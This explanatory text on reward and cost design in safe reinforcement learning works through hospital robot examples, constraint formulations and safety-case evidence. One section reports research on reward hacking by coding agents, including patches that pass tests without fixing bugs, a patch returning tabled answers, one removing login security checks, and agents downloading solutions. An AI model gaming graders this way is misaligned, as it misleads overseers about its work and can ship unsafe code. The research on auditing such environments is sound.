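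A sample of real trips can easily miss rare disasters, though. An event that happens once in 10,000 trips has only about a 26% chance of occurring in 3,000. If that event could kill someone, the hospital has to rely on people to think of it in advance, and the domain model and scenarios are meant to help them do so. Some uncertainty will remain. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) concludes that developers must show that the residual risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the system in use.

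The hospital could therefore make a narrower claim than SACE asks for. It could claim that its description includes every condition linked to harm in the hazard analysis, in the trial records or by the staff, with a measured frequency for each. A reviewer could disprove this by finding one recorded bump whose cause is missing from the description.

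## How the environment determines the reward and cost the agent receives

Bragg and Habli write that the environment "will define" the reward or cost. This seems to contradict ordinary practice, in which designers write the reward function. For example, an engineer chose the penalty of 200 for a bump in the corridor.

Both statements can be true because a reward function is only a rule for turning events into numbers. The designers choose the rule, and the environment determines which events occur and how often. If R(s, a, s′) is the number that the designers assign to action a when it leads from state s to state s′, the average reward for the action is:

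r(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × R(s, a, s′), added up over every possible next state s′.

The designers choose R, but the environment determines the probabilities p. Suppose the reward is 10 and the penalty for a bump is 200. In the corridor, where the chance of a bump is 2%, driving through a crowd is worth 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 6 on average. On a ward where patients are slower to step aside and the chance is 5%, it is worth 10 − 0.05 × 200 = 0 on average.

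In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) similarly write the expected return of a whole policy as the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a), where F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. An engineer can look up R in the code, but can't work out F without knowing the environment.

### From an event to a number

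A collision has to pass through several stages before it affects training. Suppose the front corner of the delivery robot hits a patient's crutch:

| Stage | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The robot's corner hits the crutch | The designers only thought about people's bodies |
| Sensor | A pressure switch on the bumper closes | The corner sticks out beyond the bumper |
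| Detector | Software records a contact if the switch stays closed for 50 milliseconds | The knock lasts 30 milliseconds |
| Function | The program subtracts 200 for each contact | A brushed sleeve costs as much as a broken hip |
| Number | The agent receives −200 at that step | The signal arrives after the trip has ended |
| Return | Training adds up the numbers from the trip, with later ones discounted | A late penalty counts for very little |

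The agent receives only the reward and cost values. If an earlier stage in producing those values misses a collision, the trip counts as uneventful in training, and the policy may become more likely to repeat the same behavior.

Discounting reduces the weight of delayed penalties. With a discount rate of 0.9, a penalty of 200 counts in full if it arrives on the next step, but counts as only about 24 if it arrives 20 steps later. Suppose the robot knocks over a wet-floor sign and someone slips 20 steps afterwards. Even if the software connected the fall to the robot, which is unlikely, the penalty would hardly affect how the robot treats signs. If the robot had already made its delivery and the training episode had ended, the fall wouldn't count at all.

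Under Sutton and Barto's rule, this whole path is part of the environment, but somebody still has to supply evidence that the switch, the software and the function work. This need can be easy to overlook in a simulator, because its programmers can read the exact position of every simulated person and a switch fails only if they program it to.

The choice of events also needs justifying. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of risk. Researchers used events specific to their problem, such as robot collisions or failed landings, and often left domain experts to work out the right reward values. In the hospital, those experts would include the nurses who know which kinds of knock hurt patients.

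### Cost signals in a current benchmark

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, present a set of eight simulated tasks for comparing safe-learning algorithms, each at three levels of difficulty. At every step, the simulator returns a reward for progress and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The tasks use five types of cost:

| Type | What adds to the cost | Possible equivalent for the delivery robot |
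|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hitting an obstacle or entering a marked region | Bumping into a person |
| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | Driving faster than walking pace |
| Height | Rising above a set height | Raising a parcel shelf into a low doorway |
| Contact | Touching the ground with a restricted limb | Putting a wheel on a freshly mopped floor |
| Boundary | Leaving the permitted region | Entering an operating theatre |

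Some of these costs are the same for any violation, while others grow with the size of the violation. CRAX normally assigns a fixed cost whenever the robot exceeds the speed limit. If the limit is 1 metre per second and the cost is 1, a robot receives the same cost at 1.1 metres per second as at 3, so the cost gives it no reason to slow down unless it gets back within the limit. CRAX also has a version that bases the cost on the excess speed. In this example, the cost would be 0.1 at the lower speed and 2 at the higher one.

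The shape of the function matters for hazards too. In some tasks, the cost of being in a circular hazard region is 1 − d/r, where d is the distance from the centre and r is the radius. One walking task squares this quantity. A foot just inside the edge, at d = 0.9r, costs 0.1 under the plain formula and 0.01 under the squared one. Ten such steps cost as much as one step at the centre under the plain formula, but a tenth as much under the squared one. A low cost near the edge might suit a patch of soft ground, but it would be wrong for a drop at the top of a staircase, where the edge is the most dangerous part.

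A cost signal can also leave out a harm altogether. In the Push task, a robot pushes a block towards a goal. Only the robot's own contact with a hazard incurs a cost, and the block can pass through hazards freely. A hospital robot trained this way could push a trolley into someone's ankles without penalty. In another task, the simulator checks for collisions at separate points along a robot arm, so it could miss an obstacle narrow enough to fit between them.

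These are reasonable choices for a benchmark meant to compare algorithms, and its speed limits serve the same purpose. Tomilin and colleagues set them relative to the speed an unconstrained agent reaches, so a simulated humanoid may move at up to 1.41 metres per second on the easiest level and half that on the hardest. A hospital would have to base a robot's speed limit on how badly the robot could hurt someone at each speed.

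In these results, a fixed penalty kept cost within the benchmark's limit less often on harder tasks. An algorithm that subtracted the cost from the reward stayed within the limit on seven of the eight easiest tasks but only two of the eight hardest. One that ignored cost did so on two of the easiest and none of the hardest. A third, which adjusts the weight on cost during training, stayed within the limit on all eight of the hardest tasks but didn't reach high rewards. Harder levels generally have more hazards or tighter constraints, so a penalty large enough on one level may be too small on the next.

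Making an agent safer doesn't always reduce its performance much. In one episode of a navigation task, the agent that ignored cost drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. An agent trained with a cost limit went around most of the hazards and still reached 31.

### When a penalty deters the agent

Suppose the delivery robot can take a shortcut through a waiting room or go the long way round. The shortcut earns 1 more than the long way, a collision costs 10, and the probability of a collision on the shortcut is p. Nobody uses the long route, so it has no collisions. The expected gain from the shortcut is:

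1 − 10p.

An agent that trains successfully will take the shortcut whenever p is below 0.1:

| Collision probability | Penalty | Collisions detected | Expected gain from shortcut | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | All | 0.80 | Shortcut |
| 0.15 | 10 | All | −0.50 | Long way |
| 0.02 | 51 | All | −0.02 | Long way |
| 0.15 | 10 | Half | 0.25 | Shortcut |

With a penalty of 10, the robot learns to accept any chance of a collision below one in ten, though the designers may have meant the penalty to stop it from hitting people at all. When the waiting room is quiet and p is 0.02, the robot takes the shortcut and hits someone about once in 50 trips. The designers would need a penalty above 50 to deter it.

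The last row shows the effect of a poor detector. If it misses half the collisions, the agent receives an average penalty of 0.75 per trip instead of 1.5, so it takes the shortcut even when it hits someone on 15% of trips. Doubling the penalty would correct for this, but only if the detector misses collisions at random. If it detects every collision with an adult and none with a small child, no penalty will teach the robot to avoid small children.

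A separate cost signal has the same weakness. The detector would record collisions on 7.5% of trips instead of 15%, so a hospital that allowed 10% would think the robot was within the limit. Final test results from the same detector would repeat the error. The hospital needs another way to count collisions, such as video of the trials.

False alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose the true collision probability is 2%, but the switch also records a collision on one in ten harmless trips through the waiting room. The recorded rate is then 11.8%, so the robot takes the longer route. The detour may only waste time, but it could also delay urgent medicine.

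Bragg and Habli warn that an overly protective cost or reward mechanism can remove much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, while one that is too liberal can greatly increase the risk. Whether a penalty of 10 is too protective or too liberal depends on how often people are in the waiting room and how well the switch works.

### How the environment sets the size of the penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate the required penalty from properties of the environment. They study tasks that finish when the agent reaches an end state, some of which are unsafe. A safe policy, in their definition, is one that makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible. Their penalty, unless an ordinary reward is already worse, is:

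penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D ÷ C.

D is the diameter of the environment, the longest average time any policy could take to finish the task from any state. C is its controllability, the smallest difference a change of policy can make to the chance of a safe ending, measured from the state where the change matters most. The penalty grows with D because an agent can lose more reward over a long task and so has more to gain by ending it early, even by crashing. The penalty also grows as C shrinks, because careful behaviour then improves safety only slightly.

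One of their examples shows why an agent might crash on purpose. Every step costs 1, a safe goal is two steps away, and a crash, which ends the episode, is one step away. If crashing costs no more than an ordinary step, the agent loses 1 by crashing and 2 by reaching the goal, so it crashes. It chooses the goal only if crashing costs more than 2. A delivery robot that loses a point for every step could also learn to collide on purpose if a collision ended the training episode.

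Their formula also applies to the shortcut. If each route counts as one step, D is 1. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and taking the long way raises the chance of ending safely by p, so C equals p. The penalty is 1 ÷ p, which is 50 when p is 0.02.

The penalty that Nangue Tasse and colleagues give is large enough, but a smaller one would also work, although they state that any smaller penalty leaves the best policy unsafe. In their kind of task, a collision ends the trip, so the robot wouldn't earn the 1 for the shortcut when it hit someone. A penalty of 49.5 would then be enough to deter it.

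One test of this idea used a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The simulator replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones, called "slips". When slips were more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty. It also fell into the lava more often, because it started beside the lava and no penalty could prevent every slip into it. Simply choosing an enormous penalty makes the agent take longer to learn.

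In a harder navigation task, the method failed much less often than algorithms with a cost limit of zero, though it earned less reward. Slipping had little effect in a third environment, which contained one large obstacle. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on how hard the hazards are to avoid.

The theory has two important limits. It covers only unsafe events that end the task, so it doesn't apply to a robot that brushes against someone and drives on. It also treats all unsafe endings as equally bad, a limit Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge by contrasting a broken vase with an injured baby. But the main result still matters for any safety case that relies on a penalty. If the hospital polishes its floors and the robot starts to slide, the existing penalty may be too small, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

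### Patient records as an environment

In sepsis treatment, which Jia and colleagues analysed as a clinical workflow, an agent can't experiment on patients. The AI Clinician, an agent from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, instead learned from the records of past intensive-care patients, which were its training environment. It received a positive reward if a patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and a negative reward if the patient had died.

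Doctors and patients care about survival, but it is a coarse reward signal because one number covers every dose during a patient's stay. A dangerous dose can therefore receive a positive reward if the patient survives despite it. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) reports that a safety analysis identified a related hazard in the agent's lack of fixed rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions.

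Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four unsafe decisions, drawing on clinicians' opinions and earlier research. They then counted how often the doctors in the records had made them:

| Unsafe decision | Data points where it was possible | Share in which doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
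| The highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| The highest fluid dose, despite signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

They changed the reward function to subtract 30 points for each of these decisions and trained the agent again on the records. They found the figure of 30 by trial and error, as the penalty needed to change the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't measure how much harm the decisions cause. The results cover 984,269 data points:

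| Who chose the doses | Unsafe decisions | Share of all data points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original agent | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained agent | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained agent made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors. The original agent had already achieved more than half of that reduction, and the penalty removed another 1,150 unsafe decisions, about 6% of those that remained. The retrained agent still recommended almost 19,000 doses that its developers had labelled unsafe.

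The percentages also look low because most data points gave no opportunity for any of the four decisions. At most 158,028 did, and the retrained agent made an unsafe choice in at least 12% of those. A safety case should report this rate too, because it describes the patients at risk.

Festor and colleagues also estimated each policy's value, meaning its expected return. The median was 99.5 for the original agent, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. Only the retrained agent's value includes the new penalties, so the fall from 99.5 to 90 could come from the penalties alone or partly from worse expected survival. *Rewards and reprimands* describes the retrained agent as maintaining great performance in terms of survival. This is plausible, because removing the penalties could only raise its value above 90, but Festor and colleagues would need to evaluate both agents with the original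 reward to show how much expected survival had changed.

The labels are uncertain. Some patients were probably at the end of their lives, and their doctors had chosen not to treat low blood pressure. Others may have needed unusually high blood pressure, for example after a bleed around the brain. Counting these decisions as unsafe makes the doctors look worse and penalises the agent for copying reasonable treatment. The labels can also miss harm because they cover only four situations. Festor and colleagues mention others, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure.

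The study also didn't measure whether patients would do better under the retrained agent. The records show only what happened after the doses the doctors gave, and nobody can observe what would have happened after different doses. The study therefore supports the claim that the retrained agent recommends certain doses less often for patients like those in the records, but not the claim that using it would save lives.

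### When the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can learn something its designers didn't intend even when every stage of the signal path works. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently.

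The reward function was correct and the game registered every coin. But in the training environment, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always earned the same reward, so the agent couldn't learn from the reward which one mattered. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

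An overall score can hide this failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin's position was random, but mostly because the coin happened to be in its way. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent's small advantage could easily have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from trying to reach the coin.

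More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere. But no single amount of variety works in every environment. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

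These were small agents in simple games, but a more capable agent trained in the same environments would have received the same ambiguous rewards. The delivery robot could have a similar problem. If people in the simulator always appear near ward doors, the robot might learn to slow down near doors instead of near people. It could then drive into someone in the middle of the corridor, even if the penalty for a bump were right and the detector were perfect. Engineers can check for this by placing simulated people where there are no doors, and doors where there are no people.

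### Defining reward hacking

In CoinRun, the agent missed rewards that it could have earned. In reward hacking, the agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition, which compares two reward functions. One is the proxy, the reward used in training, and the other is the true reward, which captures what the designers actually want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

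J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is the expected return under the proxy and J₂ is the expected return under the true reward. In words, switching from π to π′ improves the training score but makes the real result worse.

Suppose the delivery robot's proxy rewards deliveries and penalises waiting, while the true reward also subtracts 200 for a bump. In a crowded corridor, waiting is worth 6.36 under both. Driving through, with a 2% chance of a bump, is worth 10 under the proxy but only 6 under the true reward, so an agent trained on the proxy will drive through when it should wait. If the chance of a bump were 1%, driving through would be worth 8 under the true reward and would be the better choice under both. Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to an environment and a set of policies, so engineers can't tell from a reward function's code alone whether it is hackable.

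Their main result is that almost every pair of reward functions is hackable if the agent can choose among all possible policies, including ones that act partly at random. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one function gives every policy the same return. With a limited set of policies, a simplified reward can be harmless. For example, suppose a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms, one of which is the attic. Rewarding it for cleaning two of the rooms never gives a worse result a higher reward than a better one. But if only the attic is rewarded, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning both other rooms.

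This definition depends only on whether a bad switch is possible, however unlikely training is to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, based on a reference policy such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward when people drive normally, as a higher average speed usually correlates with a shorter commute. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this test and proves that, under its assumptions, its repaired reward functions pass.

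A hospital could use its existing robot as the reference if it had a trustworthy measure of the true reward, but the result would have the usual weakness of a comparative claim.

### Faulty graders for language models

For a language-model agent that writes software, the environment includes the files it edits and the tests that grade its work. The agent receives a reward if its change to the program, called a patch, passes the tests. A test suite that accepts bad patches is like a bumper switch that misses collisions, except that the agent can also learn to write patches that exploit the tests' flaws.

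Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks based on bugs in real software. Rajan asked an AI model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then compared their behaviour with the correct fix's. On 22.4% of the tasks, a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. With a stronger model, the figure rose to 57.8%. Some of these patches could be valid alternatives, but on 21.8% of the tasks, the stronger model's patch gave a different result from the correct fix in a case that the bug report had explicitly described.

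These figures show what an attacker can do, which may differ from what agents learn in training. Rajan therefore also examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding model. The developers had included each patch because it passed its tests. Of these patches, 19.4% gave a different result from the correct fix in a situation that the bug report described. AI reviewers judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, and other reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. No human checked these judgements. One rewarded patch recognised the tests' random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. Another rewarded patch removed security checks from a login service.

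Tests can also reject correct solutions, and an agent trained on such tests would receive no reward for those solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult tasks from the same collection, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found similar faults while training teams of language-model agents in 147 environments. They treated the environments as "part of the system under test", audited them throughout training, and made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Sixty environments had revealed some form of the reference answer, often in error messages or feedback.

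Other environments gave high scores for doing almost nothing. In one, agents had to write graphics software, but the correct output for 93% of the visible tests in one category was a failure report. Programs that always reported a failure in that category scored between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best genuine attempt scored 0.37. An engineer who saw only the rising scores could easily have thought the agents were getting better at writing graphics software.

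Fixing one fault often exposed another. After Zarov and colleagues removed correct solutions from the history of some software projects, agents downloaded the solutions from the internet instead in 24 of 66 runs. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the others. Repairs can also introduce faults. In Rajan's study, AI-written repair tests rejected the correct fix in 61.9% of the conclusive checks.

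Zarov and colleagues cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues that found that models that learned to hack rewards in coding environments also became more likely to behave badly elsewhere, including by sabotaging work. A safety case for a language-model agent therefore needs evidence about the graders used to train it, even if the agent will never write code for the customer.

Auditing a sample of rewarded work can help correct for a grader that rewards the wrong things. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model with a grader that rewarded correct answers and hacks equally. The model's reward rose while its correctness fell. The researchers then audited some of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training. Correctness rose and hacks became rarer, even when they audited only a quarter of those answers. This was a small experiment with reliable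 audits, so a hospital would have to test how reliable its own audits are.

Another useful check from Zarov and colleagues is to score trivial policies, such as giving the same answer every time, and make sure they earn almost no reward. For the delivery robot, the engineers could score a policy that never leaves the charging dock and one that always drives at full speed. The parked robot will have no collisions, so a low cost is good evidence only if the robot also delivers its parcels. If the fast robot has a low cost too, the engineers should check the bumper switch before training. During trials, staff could watch the video of one trip in four and compare the collisions it shows with those the switch recorded.

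## Turning an acceptable level of risk into a cost limit that can be tested

Once the hospital has a detector that counts bumps reliably, it needs a limit on the count. Suppose it accepts at most one injury a year that needs treatment. At 50 trips a day, the robot makes 18,250 trips a year. If one bump in ten causes such an injury, the robot can bump into people at most ten times a year, or 0.00055 times per trip. If each bump has a cost of 1, the cost limit is 0.00055 per trip.

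The earlier claim of at most 1 bump in 1,000 trips allows almost twice as many bumps as this criterion does. If nurses found that one bump in five needs treatment, the limit would halve again. The hospital also has to decide whether the limit applies to the average trip, to the worst trips or to every moment of every trip, because a policy can meet one of these limits and badly fail another.

### The constrained decision process

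Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the constrained Markov decision process as an optimisation problem. With one cost, the task is to find the policy π that solves:

maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d.

J(π) is the expected return, C(π) is the expected accumulated cost and d is the cost limit. Gu and colleagues allow several costs, each with its own limit. The hospital could therefore limit bumps into patients and bumps into staff separately, so that fewer bumps into staff couldn't make up for too many into patients.

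An agent gains nothing by staying further below the cost limit than it has to, so a well-trained agent uses the whole limit. Suppose the limit is 0.001 bumps per trip. Driving through every crowd causes an expected 0.004 bumps per trip, and waiting for every crowd to clear causes none. The best policy within the limit drives through one crowd in four and waits for the others to clear, which causes an expected 0.001 bumps per trip. When it meets a crowd, its expected return is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6.36, or about 7.27, compared with 6.36 for always waiting. An operator who has to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would still have to justify the bumps this policy causes.

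This policy also distributes the risk unevenly. Trips that start in a clear corridor have no bumps, while trips that start in a crowd have 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 on average, five times the limit. The policy passes under Gu and colleagues' definition, which averages the cost over all starting states, but fails under the definition in Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX benchmark, which requires the policy to meet the limit from every starting state. In their experiments, Tomilin and colleagues use a weaker test and call a policy safe if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25.

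### Averages, probabilities, tails and single steps

Suppose a vehicle spends 10 steps in danger on 90% of its missions and 70 steps on the other 10%. The mean is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 70 = 16. If the limit is an average of 20, the vehicle passes, even though one mission in ten goes far beyond 20. Other kinds of limit give a different answer:

| What the limit applies to | Example of a limit | Result for this vehicle | Verdict |
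|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Missions average at most 20 steps in danger | 16 | Pass |
| Probability | At most 5% of missions exceed 20 steps | 10% | Fail |
| Tail | The worst 10% of missions average at most 40 steps | 70 | Fail |
| Every mission | No mission exceeds 20 steps | Some reach 70 | Fail |
| Every step | The vehicle is never in danger | At least 10 steps per mission | Fail |

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations. Among the most popular is a limit on the average cost, but this is a poor fit for many hazards. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery is empty. If the battery holds 50 kilowatt-hours and journeys use 30 or 60 equally often, the average use is 45,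 which is within the battery's capacity, yet the car gets stranded on half of its journeys.

The right kind of limit depends on how harm builds up. A limit on the average cost suits harm that grows in proportion to the cost, such as wear on a floor. A limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold is better for harm that begins at that threshold, such as an empty battery. However, it treats a mission with 21 steps in danger the same as one with 250 if both exceed the threshold. A tail limit, usually called conditional value at risk, distinguishes them because it averages the cost over the worst missions.

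If a collision ends the mission, the average number of collisions per mission equals the probability of a collision, so an average of 0.1 is a 10% chance. The two can differ when the unsafe event can happen more than once per mission. Suppose the delivery robot enters an operating theatre on one trip in 1,000 and gets stuck there for 50 steps. The probability of a violation is 0.001, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05. If both limits were 0.01, the robot would meet the probability limit and fail the limit on the average. A robot can't meet the limit on the average and fail an equal probability limit, because the chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues describe how engineers use this inequality to replace a probability limit with a stricter limit on the average.

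A limit on accumulated cost is easier to train with than a limit on the probability of a violation. Cost adds up over time just as reward does, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight until the policy meets the limit. The probability of ever having a violation doesn't divide into steps in this way.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended a training method to cover probability limits and tried it on a humanoid robot and a small drone. When they used a probability limit directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because each ten-second episode gave only a single yes-or-no signal. They trained with an accumulated cost instead. In simulation, their policies broke the safety limits much less often than policies trained on reward alone. For a squatting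 task, a fixed penalty worked about as well, but only with the right weight, which varied greatly between tasks.

Limits on every step suit things like speed. Wachi and colleagues include a version in which the limit changes over time, as a speed limit does along a road. A computer can check speed directly, but the chance that someone is about to step out of a doorway has no exact formula, so the agent needs a learned estimate of it. In either case, no number of trials can show that something never happens, so a "never" claim needs another kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof or an override that makes the action impossible.

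### What discounting does to late harm

Many definitions of accumulated cost use the same discounting as the return:

C(π) = the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Here cₜ is the cost at step t. Injuring a patient is just as bad at the end of a trip as at the start, although a late delivery may well be worth less than a prompt one.

In a mission of 250 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and γ = 0.99, 20 unsafe steps at the start add 18.2 to the discounted cost, while 20 at the end add only 1.8. A vehicle could spend the last 123 steps, almost half the mission, in an unsafe zone and still stay below a discounted limit of 20.

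Mestres and colleagues calculate how much discounting can weaken a guarantee. Without it, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ guarantees that the probability of any unsafe step is at most δ. With discounting, even after scaling the limit to match, the guarantee weakens to δ × κ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the steps of the mission. For 250 steps and an intended limit of 10%:

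| γ | κ | Guaranteed limit on the probability of an unsafe step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 1.14 | 11.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.49 | 45% |

A policy could do much better than its guarantee, since the calculation allows for the case where all unsafe steps come late. Developers can restore the 10% by dividing the discounted limit by κ, but this makes the policy more cautious. Mestres and colleagues kept discounting because training worked better with it.

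Discounting is unnecessary in tests. Tomilin and colleagues define their cost limit with discounting but judge the finished policies by undiscounted cost, which is the better measure for a safety case. A safety case that includes a discounted cost from the training software should also include the undiscounted total.

### The goods vehicle and its requirements

Imrie and colleagues built and trained a simulated goods vehicle to demonstrate AMLAS-RL, their adaptation of the AMLAS method to reinforcement learning. Their example shows what happens when the same set of tests is applied to different kinds of requirements.

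The vehicle steers by setting the speeds of its two wheels. Its policy receives 48 sensor readings, covering 16 directions each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. Eight unsafe zones and one obstacle lie in random positions. The battery starts with 250 units of energy and loses one at each step, so a mission can last at most 250 steps.

This layout matches level 1 of Safety-Gymnasium's standard *Goal* task, which has eight hazards, one vase and the same 48 inputs. The standard task assigns no cost to hitting the vase. Imrie and colleagues treat a collision with this obstacle as catastrophic, so they could not rely on the default cost and needed to add their own penalty.

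| Requirement | What it limits | Reason for it | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The vehicle reaches the goal with energy left on at least 60% of missions | Engineers' knowledge of the task | Probability |
| Exposure | The vehicle spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | Longer exposure could put the cargo at substantial risk | Every mission |
| Collision | The vehicle hits the obstacle on at most 10% of missions | People who retrieve a damaged vehicle are at risk | Probability |

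The published wording is less precise than the table. The collision requirement attaches a "probability of 0.1" to the vehicle not hitting the obstacle, which could literally describe a vehicle that avoids the obstacle only one time in ten, though a formula elsewhere in the paper makes the intention clear. The exposure limit came from a hazard study, which found that the danger begins at a total of around 20 steps. The requirement allows 20, so it has no safety margin. It also omits the word "total", so a reader could think that the vehicle may enter a zone for 20 steps, leave, and return for more.

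### How the reward relates to the requirements

At each step, the reward was β × (previous distance to the goal − new distance), with penalties of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. β only scales the reward, although Imrie and colleagues call it a discount factor, as Safety-Gymnasium does.

When these rewards are added up without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving β times the difference between the first and last distances. In the standard task, objects lie within a square with sides of 3 units, so the most reward a vehicle can get from progress is about 4.2β. If β is 1, a collision has a cost of more than twice that, while 20 steps in unsafe zones have a total cost of 2.

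The penalty is the same 0.1 for the 21st step in an unsafe zone as for the first, so nothing in the reward corresponds to the limit of 20. Imrie and colleagues mention the constrained decision process as an alternative, but they used fixed penalties. The exposure limit therefore had no direct effect on what the vehicle learned.

The standard task also gives a bonus for reaching the goal, but the published reward doesn't include it. Without that bonus, a vehicle that hovers just short of the goal receives almost as much reward as one that arrives.

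The printed formula also appears to have a sign error. It subtracts the costs, but they are already negative (−0.1 and −10), so the vehicle would be rewarded with 10 for a collision and 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone. It could collect a reward of 50 by parking in a zone for a whole 500-step training episode. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes the costs as a deterrent and the trained vehicle didn't behave this way. The model-checking formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, which is probably another misprint. Both points can be checked in the code that Imrie and colleagues have put on GitHub. For a real vehicle, an assessor should always check the training code, because a sign error there would make the vehicle dangerous.

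### What the four sets of results show

The development team planned an initial 500 training episodes and then ran 1,000 test missions with random layouts. A separate verification team ran 500 more. It also ran 250 missions that began between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and another 5,000 to supply probabilities for a simplified model that software could analyse.

| Test | Missions | Reached goal | Hit obstacle | Neither | Average steps in unsafe zones |
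|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests | 1,000 | 60.2% | 7.56% | 32.2% | 15.94 |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 5.4% | 33.8% | 15.51 |
| Verification, near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 7.6% | 34.8% | 23.48 |
| Model checking | 5,000, to build the model | 60.4% | 5.8% | 33.8% | 17.52 |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the random trials and the model are consistent with the requirements, but that the vehicle fails the success and exposure requirements near the obstacle. They recommend returning to the training and test plans and don't treat the vehicle as ready to deploy.

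The "Neither" column isn't in the paper but follows from the other two. A test mission ends only when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or runs out of energy, so about a third of missions ended with a flat battery. Successful missions finished with 161 units of energy left on average, so they took about 89 steps. The vehicle seems either to find the goal fairly quickly or to wander until its battery runs out. This may be partly because it gets no bonus for reaching the goal.

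A flat battery is by far the most common failure, and it also affects the exposure requirement. If the vehicle runs out of power in an unsafe zone, its cargo stays there until someone fetches it, but the count of unsafe steps stops when the mission ends.

### Checking the evidence against the wording

A success rate from a limited number of trials is only an estimate. If a fraction p of n independent trials succeed, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate is:

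p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

If testers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate. For a 60.2% success rate over 1,000 missions, the margin is 3.0 percentage points, which gives the earlier interval of about 57% to 63%. Adding the verification team's 500 random missions gives 906 successes in 1,500, with an interval from 58% to 63%. The lower end is still below 60%, so the combined tests don't establish a success rate of at least 60%.

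More missions would hardly help when a vehicle is this close to the requirement. If its success rate stayed at 60.2%, the developers would need about 230,000 missions to raise the lower end of the interval to 60%. If the vehicle had succeeded on 63% of missions, 1,000 would have been just enough.

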